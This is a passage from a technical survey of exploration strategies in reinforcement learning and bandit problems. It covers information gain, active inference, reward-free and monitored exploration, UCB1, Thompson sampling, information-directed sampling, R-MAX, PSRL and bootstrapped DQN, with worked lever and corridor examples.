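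Solving the equation exactly is rarely feasible because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly. Suppose every lever gives a reward of 0 or 1 with an unknown probability. The agent can summarize its observations by counting each lever's successes and failures. After 100 pulls, there are 176,851 possible sets of counts with two levers, which a computer can handle, but about 5 × 10²¹ with ten. If the levers are independent and rewards are discounted, the agent can instead use the Gittins index, which scores each lever separately. This method does not work in environments like the robot's building, where an action also changes which choices come next. An agent that can take four actions and receive ten different observations faces about 10¹⁶ possible histories after only ten steps.

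Practical agents therefore use approximations. Some plan ahead through a sample of possible futures, and others use a simpler score for information. Information-directed sampling, for example, compares an action's expected regret with the expected information gained from it about which action is best.

### Agents that seek information for its own sake

Another approach is to make information the goal. The usual measure is information gain, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's new belief and its old one:

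information gain = Σ new(M) × log(new(M) / old(M))

The sum runs over the candidate environments M, and old(M) and new(M) are the probabilities the agent assigns to M before and after the observation. If the unknown lever gives a reward of 1, the gain is log₂(1/0.3) = 1.74 bits. If it gives a reward of 0, the gain is 0.51 bits. The probability-weighted average of these gains is the 0.88 bits given earlier.

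*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead defines information gain as the fall in entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The two definitions have the same expected value before an observation but can differ afterwards. If surprising evidence moves a belief from 90–10 to 50–50, entropy rises by 0.53 bits, but the Kullback–Leibler gain is 0.74 bits because the evidence corrected an overconfident belief.

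An agent like this is desirable because, as *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) points out, knowledge with no bearing on the current reward may be useful for a later task. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) considers an agent whose only goal is to explore an unknown environment, and derives an optimal way to do so for a broad class of environments. Expected information gains add up from one step to the next, so an agent can plan for information as other agents plan for reward.

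The knowledge-seeking agent holds a belief over a very wide class of environments and chooses actions only for the information it expects from them. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) notes that, as a program, it differs from a Bayesian reward-seeking agent only in its utility function. Laurent Orseau, who developed it, told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that for such an agent "exploration is exploitation", so the two do not conflict. He also argued that an agent can tamper with its inputs to fake rewards but not knowledge, because it would already know whatever it put there.

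Orseau's first version, from 2011, worked only in deterministic environments. It sought observations it could not predict, and he said it might stare at a detuned television for ever. *AIXIjs* (2017), a demonstration program, reproduced this failure in a small grid world with a source of random signals next to the starting square. Two agents that sought unpredictable observations stayed to watch the noise. A third, which sought information gain measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, explored normally.

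The third agent follows the design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013), which shows that such an agent does not count noise as information. For example, a screen that shows one of 256 patterns at random has 8 bits of unpredictability every time, against 0.88 for the unknown lever. But if the agent already knows that the screen is random, watching it does not change the agent's belief about the environment, so the information gain is zero. The paper also shows that the agent avoids traps it cannot leave, where it would have nothing more to learn.

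A knowledge-seeking agent values information whether or not it is useful. After one pull of the unknown lever, it has nothing more to learn from either lever, so it has no preference between them, whatever their rewards. Measuring information gain correctly keeps the agent from pursuing noise, but it can still pursue irrelevant facts. In the robot's building, the colours of 10,000 carpet tiles could contain 10,000 bits of real information, and the agent would count all of it even though none of it affects a delivery.

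Some designs combine the two aims. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes BayesExp, which normally maximizes expected reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Inq, the agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), starts exploratory expeditions at random, with a probability proportional to the information it expects from them. Both agents eventually explore where a purely Bayesian agent would stay with what it knows, but some of their expeditions lose reward on average. Many practical systems use a cruder substitute, a bonus for novelty.

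### Adding information to preference

Active inference also gives weight to both information and outcomes. It is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, associated with Karl Friston. In place of a reward function, the agent has a probability distribution over observations, with higher probability for those it prefers. It favours policies with a low expected free energy G, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes in a form equivalent to

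−G = expected information gain about hidden states + expected log probability of the observations under the preferences

*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) presents familiar theories as special cases of its formula. The formula reduces to information gain when there are no preferences, and to expected utility when no value is placed on information.

Friston and colleagues set out this division into two terms in 2015. In 2021, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley objected that the information term does not follow from the principle meant to justify it, which is that an agent perceives by minimizing a quantity called variational free energy. When they extended this quantity to future observations in what they considered the natural way, the result discouraged exploration. Expected free energy differs from their extension by an added information-gain term, so on their account, exploration comes from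 its definition. Even if they are right, minimizing expected free energy could be a useful rule for choosing actions.

An active inference agent counts information at a fixed rate, so it can also sacrifice reward for information it will never use. Suppose its preference for a reward r is proportional to exp(βr), where β sets how strongly it prefers higher rewards. With one round left, the unknown lever scores 0.61 for information (0.88 bits, converted to natural logarithms) plus 0.3β, and the known lever scores 0.5β. If β is below about 3, the agent favours the unknown lever and gives up 0.2 of expected reward. A Bayes-adaptive agent would pull the known lever, because it counts information only through its effect on later choices.

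In large problems, the information term also has to be approximated. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examined a version of the formula that has strongly influenced systems built with neural networks. The term promoted exploration as intended in one test, but in another it was strongly negative, so maximizing it did not promote exploration. Information gain is measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which cannot be negative, so the term did not measure information gain in that case.

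### Learning the best action against earning along the way

The difference between information and reward also appears in proofs about what any algorithm can achieve. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) contrast two kinds of trial in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*. In a medical trial on a severe disease, each patient who gets the worse treatment suffers for it, so the relevant measure is the cumulative regret, which is the total loss during the trial. A cosmetics company testing several formulas for a cream cares only about the one it finally sells. Its relevant measure is the simple regret, the gap between the average payout of the best option and that of the option recommended at the end. Choosing tests to make this gap small is called pure exploration.

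Bubeck and colleagues proved that an algorithm cannot do as well as possible on both. Suppose an algorithm keeps its expected cumulative regret after n pulls below a constant times some function ε(n), for all levers that pay 0 or 1. Then for any three or more such levers, with different payout probabilities all below 1, there is an ordering of the levers for which

expected simple regret ≥ (Δ/2) × exp(−D × ε(n))

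Here Δ is the gap between the best lever and the next best, and D is a constant that depends on the levers. The best achievable cumulative regret grows like the logarithm of n. By the formula, an agent that achieves this has a simple regret that shrinks no faster than a power of n. If the agent instead divides its pulls evenly, simple regret shrinks exponentially, which is much faster in the long run.

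The proof uses the case in which the best and worst levers have both failed on every pull so far, so the agent cannot tell them apart. This case is more likely when the agent has pulled them only a few times. An algorithm with low cumulative regret pulls each inferior lever only a logarithmic number of times, which limits its losses but leaves it with little data. If two levers succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, the algorithm needs to pull the worse one only about 40 times in 10,000, losing about 12 points. Splitting the pulls evenly would use the worse lever 5,000 times and lose 1,500 points.

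The advantage of an even split appears only when there are enough pulls. Bubeck and colleagues found that with a small or moderate number of pulls, some algorithms designed for low cumulative regret made better final recommendations than the even split. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which can also improve on the even split. It works in phases and drops the lever with the lowest average after each one, leaving more pulls for the levers that are hard to tell apart.

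### Exploring before the goal is known

In pure exploration with levers, the agent still sees the payouts. Amin and colleagues use the term "reward-free exploration" for methods that choose exploratory actions without using the environment's reward. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) studied how much data such methods need. Their agent first explores with no reward function. It must then use only the data it has collected to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function it receives. This suits engineers who expect to revise the reward several times before the agent behaves as they want.

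The method of Jin and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, pretend that reaching that state at that time earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Run an existing learning algorithm to find policies that reach it.
2. Pick policies at random from this collection and record what happens when the agent follows them.
3. Use the records to estimate how each action changes the state.
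4. When a real reward function arrives, plan with those estimates.

Some states are almost impossible to reach, and trying to learn about them would use up the whole budget. The method ignores any state that no policy can reach with at least a small threshold probability. Such states can add very little to any policy's return because rewards in this analysis have a fixed upper limit.

An agent that explores without knowing its reward function needs a number of episodes that grows at least as fast as S²AH²/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and ε the permitted error. If the reward function is known in advance, the figure is SAH²/ε². Not knowing the goal therefore multiplies the number of episodes by S, which is 200 in a building with 200 states. Roughly, this is because an agent that must be ready for any goal needs the probability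 of each possible next state after each action, while an agent with one goal needs only an accurate average of how good the next state will be. If the engineers would otherwise start again for each new reward function, exploring without one begins to save episodes once they have about as many reward functions as states, leaving aside the effect of episode length.

The method of Jin and colleagues comes close to this lower bound but needs more episodes when episodes are long. It also repeatedly runs an algorithm designed for low regret, although low regret is not the goal here. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) instead directly reduces the error in the estimated action values of every policy under every possible reward function.

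### Rewards the agent cannot see

In the settings discussed so far, the agent sees every reward it earns. In active reinforcement learning, it sees the reward it has earned only if it pays a query cost (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Active Reinforcement Learning*). One reason to study this setting is that people may have to work out each reward by hand, which is expensive (Schulze and Evans, 2018, *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*).

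Suppose the agent sees the unknown lever's reward only if it makes a query, which subtracts 1 from its total. If it pulls the lever without a query, it still earns 0.3 on average but learns nothing. Pulling it once with a query gives an expected total of 0.65n − 1.35, which beats the known lever only if there are at least ten rounds, compared with three when nothing is subtracted. This case is easy because one query is enough to show which lever is better. Krueger and colleagues report that calculating the long-term value of reward information is intractable even for ordinary bandits, and they test several heuristics instead. In Schulze and Evans's study, the agent knows how its actions change the state but not what rewards they earn. In one of their test environments, the best early choice depends on all the later rewards, so the agent should query everywhere.

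Sometimes an agent has to act in a particular way before it can see any reward. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of a grid with a small coin, a large coin and a button. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing the button, and it loses points on empty squares, with larger losses farther from the large coin. A common way to encourage exploration is optimism, or scoring an uncertain action near the top of its plausible range. Optimism fails here because both coins get the same high score and the small one is closer, so the agent takes it and ends the episode. The agent never sees what the coin was worth, so the coin's score stays high and the agent takes it again next time. To learn the best policy, the agent must first press the button, which earns nothing and takes it out of its way.

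*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a human supervisor who rewards an agent and then leaves the room. The agent no longer receives rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If the agent recorded each missing reward as 0, it would wrongly learn that its actions had become worthless. It should treat the reward as unknown and rely on what it learned while the supervisor was there.

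That is possible only if the agent has seen the rewards at some point or can infer them from something else. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) uses the word "hopeless" for cases such as when the rewards are never observable. For example, a delivery robot could map every corridor in a building and still not know which deliveries had earned a reward, if nobody ever reported whether a parcel reached the right person.

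## Rules for choosing between known and untried actions

Practical agents use simpler rules instead of the full Bayes-adaptive calculation. Each rule specifies what the agent stores about an action, how it chooses the next one, and what it updates after seeing the result.

To compare the rules on one problem, suppose we add a third lever to the two-lever machine. A pays 1 with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, but the agent does not know these probabilities. After 100 pulls, A has paid 25 times in 50 pulls, B twice in 5 and C 9 times in 45. B is the best lever, but by chance its average so far is only 0.4, against 0.5 for A and 0.2 for C. An agent that always pulled the lever with the highest average would now pull A, and would probably never go back to B.

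### Random trials

Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent stores the average reward and the number of pulls for each lever. With probability 1 − ε it pulls the lever with the highest average, and with probability ε it picks a lever at random. It then updates the average of the lever it pulled. With ε at 0.1, the agent pulls A 93.3 per cent of the time and B and C 3.3 per cent each. The agent therefore pulls B about once in thirty rounds, which is enough for B's average to overtake A's eventually.

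The rule gives C as many trials as B, although 45 pulls have left little doubt that C is worse than A. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) points out that this waste grows with the number of possible actions. The random pulls also never stop, so even after the agent has learned all three payout rates, it loses an average of 0.033 × (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.03 per pull, or 30 per thousand pulls, and its regret grows linearly.

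Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks at the right rate. On the nth pull they set

ε = cK / (d²n)

or 1 if this is larger. K is the number of levers, c is a constant (above 5, for example) and d must be no larger than the gap between the best lever and the next best. With c at 6 and d at 0.3, ε is 200/n. The agent pulls at random for the first 200 rounds, and by the 10,000th round it explores 2 per cent of the time. The difficulty is that the agent has to know something about the gap in advance. If the gap might be as small as 0.05, the random phase lasts 7,200 rounds.

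Auer and colleagues compared the shrinking rule with other methods on seven sets of levers, with 100,000 pulls in each run. With the best setting of c, the rule beat the others on most of the sets. But no single setting worked well on all seven, and performance dropped quickly when the setting was wrong. An agent in a novel environment has no earlier runs there to use for tuning c.

Softmax choice, or Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of an action depend on its estimate:

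P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the average reward of action a, the sum runs over all actions b, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent pulls A 70.5 per cent of the time, B 26 per cent and C 3.5 per cent. At a temperature of 1 the three probabilities are nearly equal, and at 0.01 the agent almost always pulls A.

Softmax choice ignores how many pulls an average is based on. B would still get 26 per cent of the pulls if its average of 0.4 came from 5,000 pulls instead of 5. At a fixed temperature, regret again grows linearly. In this example, it grows by about 16 per thousand pulls once the estimates are accurate. Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved better bounds for modified versions of both rules in *Finite-Time Regret Bounds for the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*.

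### Optimism

An optimistic agent may give an action a high score because the action has paid well, or because the agent knows so little about it that its plausible range is wide. Setting the initial estimates high is a crude way to get this effect. UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced for rewards between 0 and 1, calculates the top of the range explicitly (UCB stands for upper confidence bound). The agent pulls every lever once, and from then on it pulls the lever with the highest

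score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

where mean is the lever's average reward, n is the number of times the agent has pulled it and t is the number of pulls of all levers so far.

At t = 100, A scores 0.50 + 0.43 = 0.93, B scores 0.40 + 1.36 = 1.76 and C scores 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65, so the agent pulls B. If B failed every time from then on, the agent would pull it ten times before returning to A. A lever's bonus shrinks when the agent pulls it and grows slowly when the agent pulls the others, so the agent never permanently stops trying any lever.

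The size of the bonus comes from a standard inequality. The probability that an average of n rewards falls short of the true mean by more than x is at most exp(−2nx²). If x is the UCB1 bonus, this bound equals 1/t⁴, so a lever's score is rarely below its true mean, and the exceptions become rarer with time.

An inferior lever can therefore have the top score for only three reasons. The best lever's average may be unusually low, the inferior lever's average may be unusually high, or the inferior lever's bonus may still be more than half of Δ, the gap between its true mean and the best lever's. The bonus is no longer that large after 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, where T is the total number of rounds, and the two kinds of bad luck add fewer than five pulls on average. The full result is

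expected pulls of an inferior lever ≤ 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

Over 10,000 rounds, this allows 823 pulls of A, which would lose 247 points, and 209 pulls of C, which would lose 125. Because ln T grows more slowly than T, the loss per round approaches zero.

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no method can do better than logarithmic regret on every machine. Their bound applies to any rule under which the pulls of inferior levers grow more slowly than every power of T, whatever the payout rates. For rewards of 0 or 1, such a rule must in the long run pull a lever with payout rate p at least

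ln T / kl(p, p*)

times, where p* is the best lever's rate and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two payouts:

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For A this is 0.223, which gives a minimum of about 41 pulls in 10,000. For C the minimum is about 11. The UCB1 guarantee also grows logarithmically with the total number of pulls, but its upper limit is roughly twenty times the minimum.

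*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* proves the bound by comparing two machines. Lever A pays at a rate of 0.5 on the first machine. The second is identical except that A pays at a rate slightly above 0.8 and is the best lever. After m pulls of A, the second machine produces a record typical of the first with probability roughly exp(−0.223m), which is well above 1/T if m is well below ln T / 0.223. An agent that gave up on A after such a record would then make too many mistakes on the second machine to satisfy the condition.

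A refinement called KL-UCB uses the same divergence to decide which payout rates are plausible. It reduces B's score from 1.76, which is higher than any possible payout, to about 0.93. Its regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound for rewards of 0 or 1. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) records that later researchers extended this lower bound to reinforcement learning problems with many states.

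These results describe long-run averages, which limits what they imply for a particular agent. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that the Lai–Robbins bound can be far from UCB1's regret when the gap between the levers' mean rewards, measured in standard deviations of the reward, is around √(K ln T / T) or smaller. With two levers and 10,000 pulls, that is about 0.04. A single run can also go much worse than the average, which is a risk for a robot that gets only one run in one building. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the probability that an upper-confidence-bound agent's regret is proportional to T falls only as a power of T.

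### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed another rule in 1933, for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each lever's payout rate. In every round it samples one rate per lever from these distributions and pulls the lever with the highest sampled rate.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual belief is a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). If the agent starts out thinking that all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely, α is the number of successes plus 1 and β is the number of failures plus 1. The beliefs after the first 100 pulls are Beta(26, 26) for A, Beta(3, 4) for B and Beta(10, 37) for C. One round could go as follows:

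1. The agent draws 0.53 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.24 for C.
2. It pulls B, which has the highest draw.
3. If B pays, the belief about B becomes Beta(4, 4). If B fails, it becomes Beta(3, 5). The other two beliefs stay the same.

Before this pull, B had the highest draw 35 per cent of the time, which is also the probability the agent gave to B being the best lever. A success raises this to 50 per cent and a failure lowers it to 24 per cent. The rules respond to the same record very differently:

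| Lever | Record | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, τ = 0.1 | UCB1 score | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 of 50 | 93.3% | 70.5% | 0.93 | 65% |
| B | 2 of 5 | 3.3% | 26.0% | 1.76 (pulled) | 35% |
| C | 9 of 45 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.65 | under 0.1% |

Researchers proved only in 2012 that Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret, with essentially the same bound as UCB methods. Thompson sampling can do much better than UCB1 when an action has many uncertain parts. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that shows each visitor 100 of 1,000 items and earns a point if the visitor clicks on one. Over 20,000 visits, UCB1 had an average regret of 1,223, while Thompson sampling had 72. An agent that showed the items with the highest estimates, without deliberately exploring, had 135.

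The UCB1 agent did badly because it scored a list as if all 100 items were as attractive as they could plausibly be. That is very unlikely, and separate random draws for each item seldom produce it. Cutting the bonus to a twentieth reduced the regret to 115. On a smaller problem, with lists of 10 from 50 items, a UCB agent with a well-chosen bonus had a regret of 160, against 183 for Thompson sampling, but the experimenters chose that bonus by trying several on the same problem.

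If payout rates drift over time, a Thompson sampling agent that treats them as fixed becomes overconfident in old evidence. Russo and colleagues describe a version that gradually discounts past observations, so the agent stays uncertain enough to keep exploring. This version did better than the one that assumes fixed rates in their simulation of levers with drifting payouts, but no method can bring the loss per round to zero when the best lever keeps changing.

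### Information-directed sampling

Under UCB1 or Thompson sampling, an agent tries an action only if it might be the best one. But an action that can't be the best may still provide useful information, such as when a robot goes to a dead end to read a floor plan there. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives a simple example. Suppose one of 100 levers always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. An extra lever pays 1/(2k), where k is the number of the winning lever, so pulling it once reveals the winner.

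Suppose one of 100 levers gives one point and the others give nothing, while an extra lever gives at most 0.5 points but reveals which lever is the winner. UCB1 and Thompson sampling would never select the extra lever, because it can't be the best. Agents using those rules try the 100 levers one at a time and fail 49.5 times on average before finding the winner. An agent that pulls the extra lever first loses less than one point compared with an agent that knew the winner from the start.

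Information-directed sampling picks the extra lever. The agent stores a belief about the environment, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses its next action so as to minimize

(expected regret in this round)² / expected information about which action is best

Information is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief about which action is best. Pulling the extra lever has an expected regret of 0.97 and yields 6.64 bits, so the ratio of squared regret to information is 0.14. Pulling any other lever has an expected regret of 0.99 and yields only 0.08 bits, so the ratio is about 12.

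The agent may minimize the ratio by choosing at random between two actions. The earlier machine has a known lever that pays 0.5 and an unknown lever that has a 0.3 probability of always paying 1 and otherwise always pays 0. If the agent pulls the unknown lever with probability p, the ratio is (0.15 + 0.2p)² / (0.88p), which is lowest at p = 0.75. Thompson sampling would pull the unknown lever with probability 0.3.

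Russo and Van Roy show why a rule that depends only on the agent's current belief must be partly random. If a rule without randomness picks the known lever at some belief, an agent that reaches that belief will pull the known lever forever, because the pull does not change the belief. If the rule picks the unknown lever at every belief, the agent never uses the known one, even when it is better.

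A second example involves 1,024 ingredients, of which one is active. The agent can test any mixture in equal parts, and its reward is the active ingredient's share of the mixture. The best action is to use the active ingredient alone, so agents using UCB1 or Thompson sampling test single ingredients and may need about a thousand trials to find it. An agent using information-directed sampling mixes half of the remaining candidates each time and finds the active ingredient in ten trials. This does not lower its expected reward on the first trial, because a mixture of 512 ingredients has the same expected reward as a single ingredient, 1/1,024.

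The rule counts only information about which action is best, which matters when an agent could learn a lot that is of no use. Suppose a shop can display all its products and customers always pick their favourite, so displaying everything is best. A rule that adds a fixed reward for any information about a customer's tastes may lead the shop to hide the favourite to learn the customer's second choice.

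Another alternative, the knowledge gradient, scores an action by how much one observation would improve the agent's next decision. This fails when evidence has to accumulate. Suppose a known lever pays with probability 0.5, and a second lever pays with probability either 0.75 or 0.25, with a 0.2 chance that it is the higher rate. One success raises the second lever's expected payout from 0.35 to 0.46, which is still below 0.5. No single pull would change the decision, so the information score is zero and the agent never tries the second lever, however long the game lasts. Information-directed sampling counts the change in belief as valuable, so there is always some probability that the agent tries the lever.

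In simulations on standard bandit problems, information-directed sampling had lower regret than UCB algorithms and Thompson sampling. It is harder to compute because the agent has to estimate how each action would change its belief about which action is best. Like UCB1 and Thompson sampling, it does not account for how many rounds remain. A Thompson sampling agent, for example, still pulls the unknown lever 30 per cent of the time on the last round.

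### A chain of states

An agent with many states may need a long series of correct moves before it reaches anything new. Suppose a robot starts at the left end of a corridor with N positions, and an unknown reward lies at the right end. Each episode allows N − 1 moves, just enough to reach the reward if every move is to the right. If the robot tosses a coin at each position to choose left or right, it succeeds with probability 1/2^(N−1). On average, it needs about a million episodes to reach the reward when N is 21 and about a billion when N is 31.

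A small known reward at the left end makes this worse. An ε-greedy robot learns to stay there, and when ε is 0.1, the robot moves right only 5 per cent of the time. With 11 positions, its chance of reaching the right end in one episode is about one in ten trillion.

Applying UCB1 separately at each position does not solve the problem either. The robot soon learns what happens immediately after it moves right from the start, so that move has no uncertainty of its own. The unknown outcomes are many moves away. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, use the term "deep exploration" for exploration that an agent directs over several steps. A robot exploring this way plans a route to information as it would to a reward, even though the steps in between bring neither.

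### Optimism and sampling over whole environments

R-MAX, which Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, extends optimism to problems of this kind:

1. Mark every combination of state and action as unknown.
2. Pretend that taking an unknown action earns the highest possible reward for ever.
3. Work out the best policy for this imagined environment and follow it.
4. After a set number of tries of an action, replace the pretence with the recorded rewards and transitions, then plan again.

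In the corridor, a move from a given position always has the same result, so the robot needs to try it only once. A corridor with N positions has 2N combinations of position and move, and in every episode the robot heads for one it has not tried. With 31 positions, it needs at most 62 episodes, while the coin-tossing robot needs about a billion.

UCRL2, a later algorithm by Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, uses stored counts to calculate a plausible range for every reward and transition probability, instead of using R-MAX's division into known and unknown. The agent finds the most favourable environment consistent with all the ranges and follows the best policy for that environment until the count for some action in some state has doubled. Its regret grows roughly as the square root of time.

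This guarantee is of limited practical help. Osband and colleagues tested UCRL2 on a short chain in which a move to the right succeeds half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. Over 2,000 episodes, the algorithm's regret appeared to grow in a straight line, although this was consistent with the theory. They also calculated that another near-optimal result, for problems with fixed-length episodes, guaranteed only that the agent would have fewer than ten billion bad episodes on this small problem.

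Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, extends Thompson sampling. The agent keeps a probability distribution over complete models of the environment. At the start of each episode, it samples one model and follows the best policy for that model until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution with what it observed. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that PSRL's expected regret grows at most as τS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total time.

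The agent has to keep the environment it drew for the whole episode. If the robot in the corridor drew a new one at every step, it might head for a reward on the right, then for one on the left, and reach neither. With a single draw, it walks all the way to where that environment has a reward and finds out whether one is really there.

*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) reports that PSRL greatly outperforms UCRL2 in computational tests and improves the regret bound to H√(SAT), where H is the episode length. The bound is an average over environments drawn from the agent's starting belief, so it guarantees nothing about environments which that belief leaves out.

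### Bootstrapped DQN

R-MAX, UCRL2 and PSRL all require the agent to solve a complete model of its environment, which is impractical when the states are camera images or video game screens. Bootstrapped DQN, developed by Osband and colleagues, approximates posterior sampling with a neural network that has ten output units, or heads, each of which separately estimates the value of every action. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one head at random and takes the actions that head rates highest until the episode ends. It stores its experience and uses it to train the heads.

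The heads start with different random weights, so their estimates differ for actions the agent has not tried. If one head rates an untried action highly, training gradually raises that head's estimates for the earlier states that lead to it. In an episode that uses this head, the agent moves toward the untried action from the start. LEEP, the ensemble method for unfamiliar levels, also trains several policies, but it combines their outputs at every step.

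In the main test, each episode began at the second state of a chain of N states and lasted N + 9 steps, and the best policy earned 10. Osband and colleagues counted a chain as learned once the agent had earned 10 in 100 episodes. Any agent without deep exploration needs at least 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on average, which exceeds the 2,000-episode limit once N reaches 22. Only bootstrapped DQN performed well on long chains. Two versions used the same network, but one picked a new head at every step and the other followed a majority vote of the heads. Neither performed well, so how the agent used its uncertainty estimate mattered as much as having one.

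On 49 Atari video games, bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30 per cent faster on average than DQN with ε-greedy exploration, and its final scores were higher in most games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, bootstrapped DQN reached the first key after 20 million frames but did not learn properly from that success. DQN had found no reward in that game after 200 million frames. In Frostbite, bootstrapped DQN advanced quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed because training was unstable.

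Osband and colleagues suggest that random exploration does well on many Atari games because small rewards there always lie along the best route. Random exploration would fail in a game that gave a small reward for dying. In the Atari tests, all ten heads learned from the same records, so they differed only because of their random starting weights and separate training targets. This loosely approximates a belief, and Osband and colleagues warn that the approximation will not work everywhere.

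### Deciding when to explore

Even an agent with a good exploration method can explore at the wrong time. If a robot takes a wrong action one time in a hundred, it completes a known route of 1,000 steps without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts. To explore beyond the route, it should follow the route to the end and only then experiment.

In *When should agents explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) compared agents that switched between exploring and exploiting on different time scales. Some decided at every step, some decided once per episode, and others switched within an episode and explored for many steps at a stretch. Switching within episodes gave the best overall results across seven Atari games. The total amount of exploration did not reliably predict the score, which suggests that timing matters separately from amount.

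Some of these agents switched on a fixed schedule or at random, while others started exploring when their predictions had failed. In its simplest form, the signal was the gap between the value the agent expected one step ago and what it now has:

gap = | old value − (reward received + γ × present value) |

Suppose the delivery robot expects a return of 17 from pushing a door. The door is locked, so the robot receives −1 and now expects 11.87 from the corridor. With γ at 0.9, the gap is 17 − (−1 + 0.9 × 11.87) = 7.3, which is large enough that it would prompt the robot to explore. Pîslar and colleagues adjusted the threshold for exploring automatically, because rewards differ in size from game to game. In the episodes they examined, this signal concentrated exploration in some stretches.

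*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Exploration* (Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis, 2026) introduces ADEU, a method that adjusts exploration gradually instead of switching between exploration and exploitation. ADEU picks each action at random from a distribution centred on the action the current policy recommends. The distribution widens as the agent becomes more uncertain about its current state, so the agent follows its policy closely in familiar states and varies its actions widely in unfamiliar ones. Designers can choose the measure of uncertainty, such as how rarely the agent has visited the state or how much several value estimates disagree.

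One test used a grid of 1,500 by 1,500 squares with a single safe route to the goal and holes that ended the episode. ADEU learned the route in 4,515 episodes, while an agent that chose actions by upper confidence bounds needed 16,800. Neither an ε-greedy agent nor one that received a bonus for novel states learned it within 30,000 episodes. The grid suited ADEU because each correct step led to a higher reward than the one before. The theoretical result for ADEU covers only problems of this type.

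On simulated robot control tasks, the results depended on how ADEU measured uncertainty. On a humanoid walking task, the version of ADEU that set its spread by the disagreement between value estimates averaged a score of 512, while an agent that used the same disagreement as an optimistic bonus averaged 89. On Walker, a simpler two-legged robot, that version of ADEU scored 413, while an agent with a constant spread scored 564.

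ADEU responds to uncertainty in the agent's current state, whereas R-MAX plans a route to uncertain states. In a long chain of states with no reward along the way, varying single actions would still leave the agent near the start. For DeepSea, a grid version of the chain problem, Bakopoulos and Chalkiadakis used a variant of ADEU that sometimes repeats one action for a random number of steps, which makes long runs in one direction much more likely. This variant solved grids about 80 squares wide, while the best competing methods, including bootstrapped DQN, struggled beyond 60.

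### Guarantees that assume mistakes are recoverable

The regret guarantees for these rules assume that one bad choice does not spoil the agent's later choices. For UCB1, Auer and colleagues require that the expected payout of a lever stay the same whatever the agent has done before. Other guarantees rely on different assumptions with the same effect:

| Guarantee | Why a mistake does no lasting damage |
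|---|---|
| Regret bounds for ε-greedy with shrinking ε, UCB1, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling | Every lever remains available, and past pulls do not change its payout |
| Regret bounds for PSRL | The environment resets after each episode |
| Regret bound for UCRL2 | The agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average |

The regret bound for UCRL2 is proportional to the environment's diameter, which is the expected number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest. If a robot can fall down a stairwell and not get out, the diameter is infinite and the bound does not limit regret.

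A similar assumption appears in the theory of agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each policy leads the agent into a single long-run pattern of states, wherever it starts. This rules out any trap that a careful agent could avoid. Under a policy that avoids the stairwell, a robot that starts outside stays outside and one that starts inside stays inside, so the policy has two long-run patterns instead of one.

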